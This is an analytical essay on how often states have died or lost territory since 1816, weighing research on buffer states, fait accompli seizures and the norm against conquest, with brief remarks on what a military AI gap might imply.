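Lemke disputes the standard result in *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter of *How States Die*. He tests the claim that states die less often after 1945 because a norm against conquest arose, and also considers whether the norm could have helped states survive indirectly, through trade, international organisations or superpower support. He finds that death became less likely after 1945 only for territorial contenders, which govern territory without diplomatic recognition. He finds no such fall for recognised states in the developing world.

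Lemke calls this "quite anomalous", because norms between sovereign states should protect sovereign states first. He attributes it to studying only the developing world. The standard finding disappears when he leaves out the developed countries.

Most of the state deaths before 1946 on the Correlates of War list were European. Without the unifications of Italy and Germany and the conquests of the Second World War, the earlier peak is much lower, so the later decline is smaller. On this reading, the main change in 1945 was that Europeans stopped destroying each other's states, while recognised states elsewhere had been fairly safe all along.

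One reason to doubt that this undermines Fazal's result is that Lemke defines state death more broadly, including governments that collapse or lose to their own rebels. Civil wars have been common in poor countries since 1945, so such deaths could have kept his rate up while foreign conquest declined.

We can check this roughly by applying Fazal's definition to the developing world. Before 1946, eight developing states left the Correlates of War list because of foreign powers: Paraguay, Tunisia, Egypt, Korea, Morocco, Haiti, the Dominican Republic and Ethiopia. Developing countries on the list had about 2,400 state-years in that period, so the rate was about 0.33 percent a year. Since then they have had about 9,000 state-years and all four violent deaths in the table (South Vietnam, Kuwait, Afghanistan and Iraq), a rate of about 0.04 percent a year. This roughly eightfold fall is smaller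 than the worldwide one, and eight deaths against four is thin evidence, but there does seem to have been some decline.

If Lemke's nineteenth-century contenders include African and Asian kingdoms that had no European embassies, then European empires destroyed many of them, and the decline he finds for contenders is partly the end of colonial conquest. Fazal's revised list would count some of those kingdoms as states, so the two scholars might be describing the same decline under different names.

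Gleditsch's summary of the book is also milder than Lemke's chapter. Gleditsch writes that the norm appears to lower death rates "more" for contenders than for sovereign states, whereas Lemke writes "only" for contenders. A test on a small number of deaths can easily miss a real fall in the death rate, so Gleditsch's wording may be more accurate. Still, Lemke's result shows that the worldwide average depends heavily on Europe, so the 0.6 percent figure is not a reliable guide to how safe a poor, recognised state was in 1900.

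### Is 80 years long enough?

If the old rate had continued, about 72 states would have died violently between 1946 and 2025, but between two and four did. Chance can't explain a gap that large unless state deaths are linked, and they clearly are, since one government's decisions removed nine states from the list between March 1939 and the spring of 1941.

Long calm periods have occurred before. No state leaves the Correlates of War list between 1816 and 1860. If states died at a steady rate of 0.6 percent a year, the odds against such a run would be more than a thousand to one. An observer in 1859 who used this list and assumed a steady rate could have concluded that states no longer died, but thirteen then disappeared within twelve years. However, the list omits most of the world, including Sindh and Punjab, which Britain annexed in the 1840s. The wider list shows no comparable lull.

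A more cautious test counts waves of state deaths instead of individual states. On this view, there were only four waves before 1946: the unification of Italy, the unification of Germany, the colonial conquests and the Second World War. If waves had continued at the rate of four in 130 years, the chance of seeing none in the next 80 would be about 9 percent. That suggests a real change, but few statisticians would call it proof. The test probably understates the evidence, though, because it counts colonial conquest as one event when it was hundreds of decisions by several empires over a century.

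Scholars have had a similar argument about deaths in battle. An article using Correlates of War data found that the risk of dying in battle was roughly constant from 1816 to 1997. Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett (2006), in *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle*, replied that irregularities in those data had skewed the result. Using revised figures for 1900 to 2002, they found that the risk fell significantly after the Second World War. Better data did more to settle that argument than waiting for more years of evidence would have. For state death, the counts since 1945 are already good, and the uncertainty comes from the small number of independent events before then.

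Dividing the periods at 1945 also makes the later one look better by comparison, because the earlier one then ends with the worst cluster of deaths on record. Ending the earlier period in 1937 leaves about 16 violent deaths in 5,000 state-years. The rate drops by nearly half, to 0.32 percent, but is still about ten times the modern rate, even when the modern count includes Afghanistan and Iraq.

How victors have treated defeated states is better evidence of a change in 1945 than how long conquest has been rare. Several times since then, a strong state has had a weaker one entirely in its power and let it survive as a state. Fazal points out that the Soviet Union installed a friendlier government in Hungary in 1956 but claimed no Hungarian land. Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia after invading in 1978, apart from a claim to some disputed islands. In 1866, by contrast, Prussia defeated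 Hanover and annexed it within months.

This record doesn't show that violent state deaths will stay rare, but it would take a very large number of them to bring the average back to its pre-1946 level. If a war on the scale of Germany's early conquests destroyed nine states tomorrow, the rate of violent state death since 1946 would rise to about 0.1 percent a year, roughly a sixth of the earlier rate.

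## Were weaker and less modern states the ones that died?

If rivals conquer states that fall behind, most of the states that died violently should have been weak for their time. Fazal tested this and found that the relationship between a state's power and its survival was "tenuous". Location mattered more, and the states in most danger were buffer states, which lie between two rivals.

### Caught between two rivals

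A buffer state, a small country between two hostile powers, can be invaded even when both would rather leave it independent than pay to occupy it. Each fears that the other will take it and gain strength and a better position to attack. They could promise to leave it alone, but a government planning an invasion would make the same promise, and no higher authority would punish it for lying. Each power therefore has a reason to invade first. A state with only one strong neighbour is safer, because that neighbour doesn't have to worry that a rival will take it first.

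Even a weak suspicion that a rival will seize a buffer state can start an invasion. Let *c* be a state's loss from seizing the buffer itself, *L* its loss if the rival seizes it, and *q* the chance that the rival will. Waiting has an expected loss of *qL*, so the state loses less by seizing the buffer if *q* is greater than *c*/*L*. If *L* is ten times *c*, any suspicion above 10 percent is enough. Each side also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which makes both more suspicious.

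The buffer's own army affects *c*. If it tripled the cost of invasion, each rival would hold off until its suspicion reached 30 percent, and would also have less reason to suspect the other. So under this theory military strength could help a buffer survive, and only the data can show whether it did.

Fazal identified buffer states by drawing lines between the outer borders of each pair of long-standing rivals and counting any state inside them, unless an ocean separated the rivals. Belgium, Korea and Jordan qualified. According to study notes on her article, a buffer state's yearly risk of violent death was about 2.4 times that of a similar state elsewhere, and its yearly risk of death of any kind was about 3.1 times as high.

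If buffers made up a fifth of state-years before 1946, the overall rate of violent death, 0.6 percent a year, would split into about 1.1 percent for buffers and 0.5 percent for other states. Over 50 years, a buffer would have had a 43 percent chance of dying violently, compared with 21 percent for any other state. Whether a state existed before or after 1945 mattered even more than whether it was a buffer. If the two effects multiply, as her model assumes, a buffer after 1945 faced about one-seventh the risk of a non-buffer before 1946.

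The definition of a buffer state leaves out some states that died for much the same reason. The United States occupied the Dominican Republic in 1916 partly because it feared a German foothold in the Caribbean. The country didn't count as a buffer because an ocean separated the two rivals.

Lemke found strong support for the buffer effect in *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter of *How States Die*, even though he studied different states and defined state death more broadly. He also tested a rival explanation, that disagreements over territory both put states between enemies and cause their deaths, and found no support for it. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen had earlier found that involvement in a territorial dispute reliably predicted state death. The two results could both be right, since they come from different sets of states, but only the buffer effect has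 held up in both sets.

According to the same chapter, buffer states die more often partly because they lose more wars than other states do, so military strength still matters. A buffer may have a respectable army by world standards and still be much weaker than the two powers beside it.

### Losing is dangerous, but winning doesn't help

Fazal measured power with the Composite Index of National Capability, a standard score in political science. Neither this score nor having an ally made a significant difference to a state's risk of violent death. Among buffer states, the more powerful ones had a slightly lower risk of death overall, but not of violent death.

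Lemke also concludes that state strength is unrelated to state death, and that states which win conflicts don't survive longer. But according to Gleditsch's summary, his book contains evidence that defeat raises the risk of death.

These findings can all be true at once. Suppose that in some period 2 percent of states that stay at peace die, as do 2 percent of those that fight and win and 8 percent of those that fight and lose. States that win wars are then no more likely to survive than states that stay at peace, but states that lose are four times as likely to die as either. A government in that position needs to avoid losing wars, either by having a strong army or by staying at peace.

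Lemke's result on strength is less informative about rivalry than it seems. Many of the deaths he counts, such as those of governments that lost to their own rebels, had little to do with the state's army being weaker than foreign ones. He also left out the developed world, so his comparison can't show what happens when the gaps in strength are widest.

### How a strong army can help without showing up in the data

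States with dangerous neighbours usually spend more on defence, so strong armies are more common in the places where states die. The invented figures below show how this can distort a comparison of strong and weak states.

| | Weak army | Strong army |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet region | 80 states, 8 die (10%) | 20 states, 1 dies (5%) |
| Dangerous region | 20 states, 8 die (40%) | 80 states, 16 die (20%) |
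| Both regions | 100 states, 16 die (16%) | 100 states, 17 die (17%) |

A strong army halves the risk of state death in both regions, yet the combined totals make it look useless. Fazal's model partly avoids this problem by comparing buffer states with other buffer states. But a yes-or-no label is a crude measure of danger, and it put the Dominican Republic among the safer states in 1916, the year the United States occupied it.

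The top left cell of the table matters as much as the bottom right. Many weak states survive because no strong state wants their land badly enough. Latin America is a partial test, since its states fought each other hard in the nineteenth century. The Loop's *What Ukraine and Russia might look like after the war* points out that they all survived, although winners and losers developed differently afterwards, and the losers were more likely to dismantle the state institutions they had built for war. Paraguay is a partial exception, because it dropped off the Correlates of War list of states for several years after a crushing defeat, but losing a war in the region usually didn't destroy a state.

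The power score is another problem. It averages a country's share of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, soldiers and military spending. A country with 30 percent of the world's people and none of the other five would score 0.05, about twice the average when there are 42 states, the typical number before 1946. The score doesn't directly measure how well trained soldiers are or how old their weapons are, although military spending gives a hint. It therefore measures size far better than military lag, but the argument about AI depends on lag. The score also doesn't account for a country's neighbors.

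Finally, 35 violent deaths are too few to reliably detect a moderate effect. Suppose half of all states were weak and died at one and a half times the rate of the others. With 35 deaths, a study would fail to detect this difference about three times in four. If weakness had been as dangerous as being a buffer state, Fazal would probably have detected it. Her evidence therefore counts against a very strong link between size and survival among the states on her list. But she could easily have missed a moderate link, or a link between survival and the quality of a state's army.

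### The states missing from the list

The widest military gaps of the nineteenth century were between European empires and the states of Africa and Asia, and Fazal's data leaves out most of those African and Asian states. Butcher and Griffiths count about 219 states in 1820 in *Before Colonization*, according to the Asian Review of Books. The Correlates of War list had 23 at about that time, so it left out roughly nine in ten.

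The two counts converge around the First World War, when colonisation was at its height. The number of states on the Correlates of War list roughly doubled over the century before the war. If the wider list had fallen to a similar number, about 50, by 1914, it had lost more than three-quarters of its states, a net loss of about 1.6 percent a year. Not all of that loss was due to conquest, but colonial conquest accounts for a large share of it.

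This is the best evidence that falling behind could lead to a state's destruction, and it also explains why Fazal's test might have missed the effect. Britain and France were less likely to send diplomatic missions to places they meant to annex, and the Correlates of War list requires those missions. Comparing strong and weak states within the list therefore leaves out many of the states that were destroyed.

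The empires were far better armed than the states they conquered, but they also didn't regard most of these states as having the same rights as European ones. *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich 2025) gives reasons to think the second difference mattered a great deal. Between 1815 and 1914, European states never conquered territory from one another's formally established colonies, though they had often done so in the eighteenth century and were taking land from non-Europeans throughout. This held even when they were at war, as when France fought Spain and the Netherlands, and when Britain and France fought Russia in the Crimean War.

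Strength alone did not decide who lost territory. Goettlich notes that stronger powers respected the colonies of small European states such as Belgium, but not the territory of the Ottoman Empire, a much larger power whose integrity they had formally committed to in 1856. Italy took Tripolitania, in modern Libya, from the Ottomans in 1911. Goettlich argues that Europeans recognised rights among states they considered "civilised", and didn't count the Ottomans among them. Europeans also had less cause to fight each other in the colonies, because the wish to unite a nation, which justified many conquests inside Europe, didn't apply there.

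Two crises that nearly led to war suggest that strength still mattered among European empires. In 1898, Britain and France both claimed Fashoda, on the upper Nile, and both made long legal arguments for their claims. Goettlich accepts that France withdrew because it wasn't ready to fight Britain. In 1885, Russian troops beat an Afghan force near Panjdeh, in a country whose foreign relations Britain controlled. The two empires came close to war, but a joint boundary commission kept working, and Russia kept Panjdeh in exchange for other land. Goettlich treats the bargain as a sign of respect for boundaries, which is fair for Britain and Russia, but Afghanistan still lost a place that its soldiers had tried to defend.

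The restraint protected the colonies of European states, but not independent states that European settlers had founded. Britain annexed two of these, the Boer republics in southern Africa, during the war of 1899–1902. The restraint ended with the First World War, in which Germany lost its colonies.

It is hard to separate the effect of outdated weapons from the effect of exclusion, because the states that Europeans refused to recognise as equals mostly had the oldest weapons. But Europeans excluded Ashanti throughout the nineteenth century, so exclusion alone can't explain why it defeated a British force in 1824, when the gap in weapons was fairly small, and lost its independence in 1896, when the gap was enormous. Both causes probably mattered, because exclusion made conquest acceptable to Europeans and the widening gap made it easier.

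Which cause mattered more affects what this history implies for AI. Almost every country today has the recognition that Ashanti lacked. If the colonised states were destroyed mainly because they lacked recognition, a recognised country that falls behind in military AI isn't in their position. If the main cause was the gap in weapons, recognition might protect a country only while that gap stays small, and AI could conceivably make it as wide as it was in the 1890s.

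### What strong selection looks like

Early modern Europe is the classic case of selection by war. The American sociologist Charles Tilly argued that the rising cost of war there favoured large states, which conquered smaller ones and used the resources they gained to fight again. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) tested this argument by matching maps of European borders between 1490 and 1790 with records of 346 wars between states.

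Cederman and colleagues measured how concentrated territory was in Europe by squaring each state's share of the total area and adding up the results. The sum is the chance that two places picked at random belong to the same state. It rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790, which is equivalent to going from eleven states of equal size to about four. States that had gained land through war tended to gain more in later wars, and states that had lost land tended to lose more. When the researchers compared each state only with itself over time, the effect of past gains became too small to distinguish from zero. The effect remained in a similar check on pairs of states, which is the more direct test because it matches each gain to the state that lost the land.

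Small states died far more often than large ones in wartime. In peacetime large states died more often, since states also disappeared through dynastic unions. Overall, larger states were more likely to die, and Cederman and colleagues found little support for a "Darwinian" process driven purely by conquest. The number of states fell only from 263 to 215 in three centuries. Selection shifted land between states more than it reduced their number, so states can be under considerable pressure even when few of them die.

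States with more modern governments did not reliably fare better under this pressure either. The Habsburg and Russian empires expanded the most before the French Revolution, despite what Cederman and colleagues call their "relative backwardness", and although they were slow to replace rule through local nobles with direct rule. Russia did modernise its army after Peter the Great fought the Swedes, which helped it conquer Livonia, on the Baltic coast. So a state could apparently keep up militarily while its other institutions lagged.

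The concentration of territory in Europe stayed above 0.3 throughout the nineteenth century and peaked at about 0.37 during the Second World War. It then fell, reaching 0.17 after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. Europe had last been that fragmented in the early seventeenth century.

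## Has conquest ended, or only become smaller?

Defeated states have often lost a province but survived, and rates of state death don't include such losses. Many political scientists came to believe that this milder kind of conquest had also almost ended after 1945.

The best-known evidence that conquest declined after 1945 comes from Zacher's *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001). Before 1945, nearly 80 percent of wars over territory ended with land changing hands, but afterwards only about 30 percent did. Zacher linked the fall to growing acceptance of a territorial integrity norm, the shared understanding that states may not take each other's territory by force. *The Puzzle of Peace* (2016), by Gary Goertz, Paul Diehl and Alexandru Balas, found conquest almost absent after 1975.

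Altman disputes this, using a list of 151 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2018. He counts an attempt when one state uses military force to seize disputed territory from another without consent and intends to keep it. Since 1945, states have tried to conquer an entire state only four times, but part of a state 65 times. About half of attempts succeed, a rate that has stayed fairly steady. Altman also found that Zacher's coding was inconsistent. With consistent coding, the share of territorial wars since 1945 that redistributed land rises from about 30 percent to 59 percent.

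A fall from nearly 80 percent to 59 percent is much smaller than a fall to 30. It might even be chance, since a sample of about twenty wars would have a margin of error of roughly 20 points. But these percentages only describe the outcomes of wars that had begun. If territorial wars became rarer, states could be much safer even if the remaining wars changed borders as often as before.

### Rarer as well as smaller

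Altman's own totals suggest that attempts became rarer. Of his 151 attempts, 82 took place from 1918 to 1945, or almost three a year. The other 69 took place since then, or just under one a year, although there were far more states to attack. A state's yearly risk of facing an attempt of any size fell from nearly 5 percent to about 0.65 percent. The earlier period sets an unusually high baseline, however, because it includes most of two decades of German, Italian and Japanese expansion.

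Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together*, provides a longer series, which runs from 1816 to 2025 and covers forced changes to borders between independent states, whether through conquest, annexation, occupation or a transfer made under threat. The number of changes declines after the Second World War, and the decline is clearer when he divides that number by the number of neighbouring pairs of states. So conquest continued, as Altman argues, but it became less common, as the older scholars argued.

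Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, law professors at Yale, measured the size of conquests as well as their number. In *Outlawing war, it actually worked*, an article that Gulf News reprinted, they report about one conquest every ten months between 1816 and 1928, taking an average of 114,088 square miles a year. Since the Second World War there has been one about every four years, and the yearly average has been 5,772 square miles. (They credit a 1928 treaty outlawing war with much of this change.)

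Dividing area by frequency gives an average conquest of about 95,000 square miles before 1928, roughly the area of the United Kingdom, and about 22,000 since the Second World War, roughly the area of Croatia. Conquests per year fell to about a fifth of their old level and their average size to about a quarter, so the two changes contributed almost equally to the fall in the amount of land taken. A typical modern seizure is probably much smaller than Croatia, because a few large conquests can dominate an average that also includes reefs and border posts.

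### What the different counts leave out

Scholars who say conquest has ended and those who say it continues often agree on the facts of each case but disagree about which cases to count. Altman's reanalysis depends on four choices, which the table applies to five well-known attempts at conquest.

| Attempt | Whole states only | Successes only | Recognised changes only | Violent cases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
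| South Vietnam, 1975 | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Falkland Islands, 1982 | Left out | Left out | Left out | Counted |
| Kuwait, 1990 | Counted | Left out | Left out | Counted |
| Kargil, 1999 | Left out | Left out | Left out | Counted |
| Crimea, 2014 | Left out | Counted | Left out | Left out |

A researcher who applied all four restrictions would find one conquest among these five, and none after 1975.

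Counting only attempts to conquer whole states has the largest effect, because it excludes 65 of the 69 conquest attempts since 1945. This is the right choice for studying state death, but people sometimes use the resulting decline as evidence about conquest in general.

Counting only successful conquests leaves out about half the attempts. That makes sense for measuring how much land states have lost, but less sense for measuring whether governments are still willing to take land. Iraq was willing in 1990, even though it had to give Kuwait back.

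If only legally recognised conquests count, their number can fall even when states seize as much land as before. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, notes that formal boundary changes and peace treaties have declined or disappeared, while wars continue and other states often refuse to recognise the results as legal. Turkey has controlled northern Cyprus since 1974, but most maps still show the island under one government, and a dataset of recognised borders would miss the change in control. Recognition matters a good deal to a conqueror that wants to trade and borrow, but the victim has lost the land either way.

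Leaving out bloodless seizures has a similar effect. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, The Economist used Altman's data to show that violent bids for territory had fallen from roughly one a year to almost none. It also used Correlates of War data to report that no large conquest took place between the late 1970s and the seizure of Crimea. Both statements are compatible with Altman's argument, because the seizures he thinks others have overlooked are mostly small, and many killed nobody.

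### How to take land without a war

Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, defines a fait accompli as imposing a limited gain without permission, hoping the adversary will relent rather than escalate. He compares a state that wants its neighbour's land to an armed robber who wants a man's wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take it, or threaten to shoot unless he hands it over. In a fait accompli, he grabs the wallet and bets that the man won't attack him to get it back.

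A state using this method needs only to reach the land first. It doesn't have to disable the victim's army or make the victim believe a threat beforehand. Once the land is taken, the victim must decide whether to start a war. Suppose the lost land is worth *v* to the victim, and a war to recover it would bring losses worth *k* and succeed with probability *r*. The victim gains by fighting only if *rv* is greater than *k*. The method therefore works only for limited aims, because a challenger that takes too much land raises *v* until fighting becomes the better choice.

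If a war would do the challenger ten times as much harm as the land is worth, and it would lose the land as well, seizing the land is worthwhile only if the chance of war is below about 9 percent. Seizures of small islands have led to war much less often than that. Altman counted 36 seizures of islands between 1918 and 2018, some of them repeat seizures of the same island, and only the one in the Falklands led to war.

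Russia's seizure of Crimea worked, at least for some years. In late February 2014, days after Ukraine's president fled the country, Russian soldiers without insignia took over the Crimean parliament and surrounded Ukrainian bases. Russia annexed the peninsula on 18 March. Ukraine's new government had a weak army and feared a wider invasion, so it withdrew its troops without trying to retake the territory. Hardly anyone died. Crimea was an unusual target because it had about two million people and thousands of Ukrainian soldiers. The seizure seems to have depended on the turmoil in Kyiv and on the Russian forces already stationed at the naval base in Sevastopol.

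Argentina's military government expected something similar when it landed troops on the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982. The islands had about 1,800 inhabitants and a few dozen British marines. The Argentine troops had orders to avoid killing them, which should have made it easier for Britain to accept the loss. Britain instead sent a fleet 8,000 miles and recaptured the islands in ten weeks, in a war that killed about 900 people. *War Has Almost Ceased to Exist* puts the cost of the war and of the defences Britain built there in the 1980s at over $3 million per islander. The islands' economic value could not have justified this spending. Britain was also fighting for the principle and its reputation, so *v* was far higher than the Argentine government had assumed.

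A challenger can misjudge an undefended target, as Pakistan did in 1999 in Kargil, a mountainous district on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. Indian soldiers used to leave their highest posts there each winter. Early that year, Pakistani troops occupied the empty heights, which overlooked the main road supplying Indian forces further north. India discovered them in May and fought its way back up the slopes. Roughly a thousand people died on the two sides combined. By the end of July, India had recovered nearly all the ground and Pakistan had pulled back. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before, and Pakistan may have thought this would discourage India from responding. India counterattacked anyway, but stayed on its own side of the line.

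Altman warns that China could copy the Kargil method in the South China Sea by occupying islets when bad weather forces their garrisons to evacuate. He recommends keeping a small force on such islets as a tripwire, because a challenger that has to kill soldiers to take one is more likely to provoke a war. But sending the force can itself provoke a rival, and the marines in the Falklands didn't deter Argentina.

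### The move to empty land

Altman found that the targets of conquest attempts changed around 1980. The share aimed at unpopulated territory rose from 28 to 60 percent, and the share aimed at territory with no garrison rose from 31 to 60 percent.

These shares could have risen without any growth in the number of attempts on empty land. For example, if there were 28 attempts on unpopulated territory and 72 on populated territory, and only the latter fell, by about three-quarters to 19, the unpopulated share would rise from 28 to 60 percent. This fits Altman's finding that seizures of small territories with few people and no garrison have not declined. It suggests that governments mostly gave up conquests that were likely to start a war but continued to seize territory when war was unlikely.

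Altman concludes that states feel more constrained from starting wars than from taking territory. If they objected to taking territory itself, seizures of reefs and empty valleys should have declined too. But a government might object much more strongly to conquering people than to occupying uninhabited land, so the pattern doesn't fully distinguish fear of war from moral restraint.

The number of states roughly tripled over the same period, so if the number of small territories seized each year has stayed the same, the average state's risk has fallen by about two-thirds. Many of the new states also brought new borders to dispute, so a steady number of seizures reflects some restraint even over small territories.

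Schultz adds that later conquests more often involve territory whose ownership was contested or had never been settled. Russia's war against Ukraine departs from this pattern, because Russia has seized large areas that the world, including Russia in the 1990s, had recognised as Ukrainian. In 2022 it claimed to annex four more regions, all populated and heavily defended.

### When the victim fights back

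Small land seizures still cause large wars. Nine of the 18 interstate wars between 1976 and 2006 began with a conquest attempt, and each time the state that made the attempt lost the war. Somalia invaded the Ogaden region of Ethiopia in 1977 and had to retreat the following year. Uganda seized a strip of northern Tanzania in 1978. Tanzania's army then drove the Ugandans out, marched on to their capital and overthrew Idi Amin.

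If each side had an even chance in such a war, the probability of the initiators losing all nine would be 1 in 512. But these wars aren't a random sample of conquest attempts, because victims choose whether to fight over a small loss and are more likely to fight when they expect to win. A victim too weak to recover the land often only protests, and the case never enters a list of wars. Half of all attempts can therefore succeed even though the initiator lost every war on the list.

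Military strength therefore seems to matter more for reversing a seizure than for deterring one. Argentina was weaker than Britain, and Pakistan was weaker than India, yet both seized territory anyway. Britain and India were then strong enough to reverse the seizures. Ukraine had no comparable means of retaking Crimea in 2014.

### Why fight over so little?

States have gone to war over places with almost no resources and few or no inhabitants. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, conclude that the economic or ethnic value of disputed land does little to explain which disputes have escalated since 1945. They argue that states more often seize territory "to be seen seizing it". In their account, officers take small pieces of disputed land to gain promotion or political office, especially in countries where the army has a lot of political power.

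This helps explain gambles that look foolish for the country as a whole. An officer may win fame if a seizure succeeds and lose only a posting if it fails, while the whole country suffers if it leads to war. We would therefore expect him to accept a much higher risk of war than a government thinking only of the national interest would. Pervez Musharraf, the army chief behind the Kargil operation, suffered little from its failure and took power in a coup that October.

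*Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means* examines how leaders' fear of losing office affects land grabs. It finds that growing turbulence at home makes land grabs more likely, and that leaders who are both at high risk of overthrow and poorly informed about the rival make seizures that carry a greater risk of escalation. One of its cases is Argentina's seizure of the Falklands. Three days before the landing, large crowds protested against the government in Buenos Aires. The president, General Leopoldo Galtieri, lost power within days of the defeat.

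These accounts don't conflict much, because in a military government the officers who seek glory and the leaders who fear overthrow can be the same people. Both imply that falling behind militarily is only one of several things that make a state a target, so a dispute with an unstable neighbour may be more dangerous than an old air force.

Altman's book *Taking Territory* (2026) also finds that many of these seizures come from concerns about image, domestic politics and officers' ambitions. It covers 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the summary by the Dickey Center at Dartmouth College (2026). That is 24 more than in the earlier article, though the book adds only six years. If all 24 had happened in those six years, conquest attempts would have become four times as frequent as their average since 1945. More likely, Altman also found older cases he had missed.

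### The yearly risk of losing territory

There were 65 attempts to take part of a state's territory between 1946 and 2018, over about 10,600 state-years, which makes a yearly rate of about 0.6 percent per state. Even if all 24 new cases in *Taking Territory* were attempts of this kind after 1945, the rate would rise only to about 0.75 percent.

Since about half of attempts succeed, the yearly chance of losing land to one is about 0.3 percent. Hathaway and Shapiro's figure for conquests since the Second World War is lower, at 0.17 percent, probably because Altman's list includes more tiny seizures.

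| Event | Yearly chance per state | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest of any size, 1816–1928 (Hathaway and Shapiro) | 1.33% | 49% |
| Attempt on part of a state, 1946–2018 (from Altman's data) | 0.6% | 26% |
| Successful attempt on part of a state, 1946–2018 (same data) | 0.3% | 14% |
| Conquest of any size since the Second World War (Hathaway and Shapiro) | 0.17% | 8% |
| Violent state death, 1946–2025 | 0.017–0.033% | 0.8–1.7% |

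Since 1945, the average state has been about as likely to face an attempt to seize part of its territory as a state before 1946 was to be destroyed by force. It has been roughly ten to twenty times as likely to lose some territory as to be destroyed.

This changes the estimate of how much a state risks by lagging militarily. If half of all states lag, and every attempt since 1945 had been against one of them, their yearly risk of losing land would have been about 0.6 percent. This upper limit is about nine times the one for violent death, but the likely loss is far smaller. In the earlier model of rivalry, *p* goes up but *L* goes down, and for an uninhabited reef *L* is close to zero. A government would be unlikely to reorganise its whole army to avoid losing a reef. The risk of losing a region like Crimea, with its people and harbour, is a much stronger reason to keep up.

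The risk is also spread less evenly than the averages suggest. Schultz estimates that in 2025 only 24 pairs of neighbouring states, or 7 percent, had an active territorial dispute in which either side had used or threatened force within the past twenty years. Another 7 percent had an unresolved dispute that had been quiet for at least that long. If all the attempts fell on these roughly 48 pairs, at the average rate since 1945, each pair would have a nearly 2 percent chance of one each year, or about 60 percent over 50 years. These figures are rough because they leave out rivals that aren't neighbours, such as Britain and Argentina. For the other 86 percent of neighbouring pairs, which have never had a territorial dispute or have settled their last one, the risk must be very small.

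## Did a norm against taking territory cause the decline?

Many scholars, including Zacher, credit the territorial integrity norm with making conquest rarer. The norm and the decline are certainly real, but it's harder to show that the norm caused the decline. Versions of the norm existed more than a century before the decline, much else changed in 1945, and many of the governments that obeyed the norm may not have wanted anyone else's land.

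### The texts

The new republics of Latin America adopted a norm against taking territory early. When Spain's empire broke up in the 1810s and 1820s, they settled on *uti possidetis* (Latin for "as you possess"), by which each state kept the borders of the colonial province it replaced. Goettlich cites a survey in which South American jurists almost unanimously rejected any right of conquest, yet their states fought several wars of conquest in the same century. Chile, for example, took Bolivia's entire coastline in a war that began in 1879.

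Article 10 of the Covenant of the League of Nations (1919) obliged members to respect one another's territorial integrity and preserve it against external aggression. Its chief sponsor was the American president Woodrow Wilson. Fazal points out that Wilson could easily support the principle because the United States had finished expanding, and that he didn't extend self-determination to the Egyptians or Indians who asked for his support. The Covenant also left war legal, as long as members waited three months before starting one.

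The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 was stricter about war, but its text doesn't mention territory. Its parties condemned "recourse to war for the solution of international controversies" and renounced it as a tool of policy. Three years later Japan overran Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and set up Manchukuo, a nominally independent state, there. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, announced that the United States would not recognise any situation or treaty brought about in violation of the Pact, and the League's Assembly adopted similar wording. Goettlich notes that Stimson's policy began as an attempt to enforce the Open Door, the older American demand for equal access to trade in China.

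Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter (1945) bans the threat or use of force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. States may still fight in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The Charter left unclear whether a state could keep land it had taken in a lawful war of self-defence. In 1970 the General Assembly's Declaration on Friendly Relations settled the question by ruling out any acquisition of territory by force.

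African governments had by then adopted an even stricter rule. At Cairo in 1964, members of the Organisation of African Unity promised "to respect the borders existing on their achievement of national independence". Methfessel (2025), in *Territorial Conflicts on the World Stage*, calls this the most rigid version of the norm to date. He traces it to fears that African states would fight each other over land and that former colonial powers would break them up, as Belgium seemed to be doing when it backed Katanga's secession from Congo in 1960. Somalia, which claimed parts of Ethiopia and Kenya, didn't share the consensus.

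The same governments were much more lenient about land that Europeans still held. India seized Goa from Portugal in December 1961, and most Asian and African states sided with India at the United Nations. Indonesia then threatened to take West Papua from the Netherlands. The United States didn't want Indonesia to turn to the Soviet Union, so it pressed the Dutch to hand over the territory. In 1969 Indonesia staged a vote there in assemblies whose members it had picked, and a large majority of the General Assembly accepted the result.

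### Who made the rule work?

Fazal attributes the norm to the United States, which wrote it into the UN Charter and, as the strongest power after the Second World War, saw enforcing it as a way to keep the world stable. She argues that some states obey it because they have no territorial ambitions, and others because they find conquest unthinkable, value stability, or fear punishment.

Zacher gives more weight to the industrialised countries generally, especially their fear that a dispute over land could start another world war. He thinks self-interest mattered more than principle, and that developing countries came to support the norm for their own reasons. He concludes that "no single factor explains the support" even within one group of states.

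Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, in *The Internationalists* (2017), trace the decline to the outlawing of war in 1928. They argue that once war was illegal, the winner no longer gained a right to anything by winning.

Other international lawyers separate the ban on war from the ban on annexation. A state can start an illegal war without annexing anything, as the United States arguably did in Iraq, and it can win a legal war and then try to keep land. These lawyers regard the ban on annexation as a foundation of the legal order because it supports peace, settled borders and self-determination. They credit the newly independent states with completing the ban around 1970.

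Altman doubts that a rule about land did much at all. He thinks states avoid starting wars, so conquest declined because war did.

| Account | When conquest should fall | What else we should see |
|---|---|---|
| Fazal | After 1945 | More conquest where the United States won't enforce the rule |
| Zacher | Gradually after 1945 | Restraint even among states with no American patron |
| Hathaway and Shapiro | After 1928 | Reversal of conquests made after 1928 |
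| The ban on annexation | Mostly after about 1970 | States that invade others but don't annex them |
| Altman | Whenever war declines | Seizures that carry little risk of war continuing as before |

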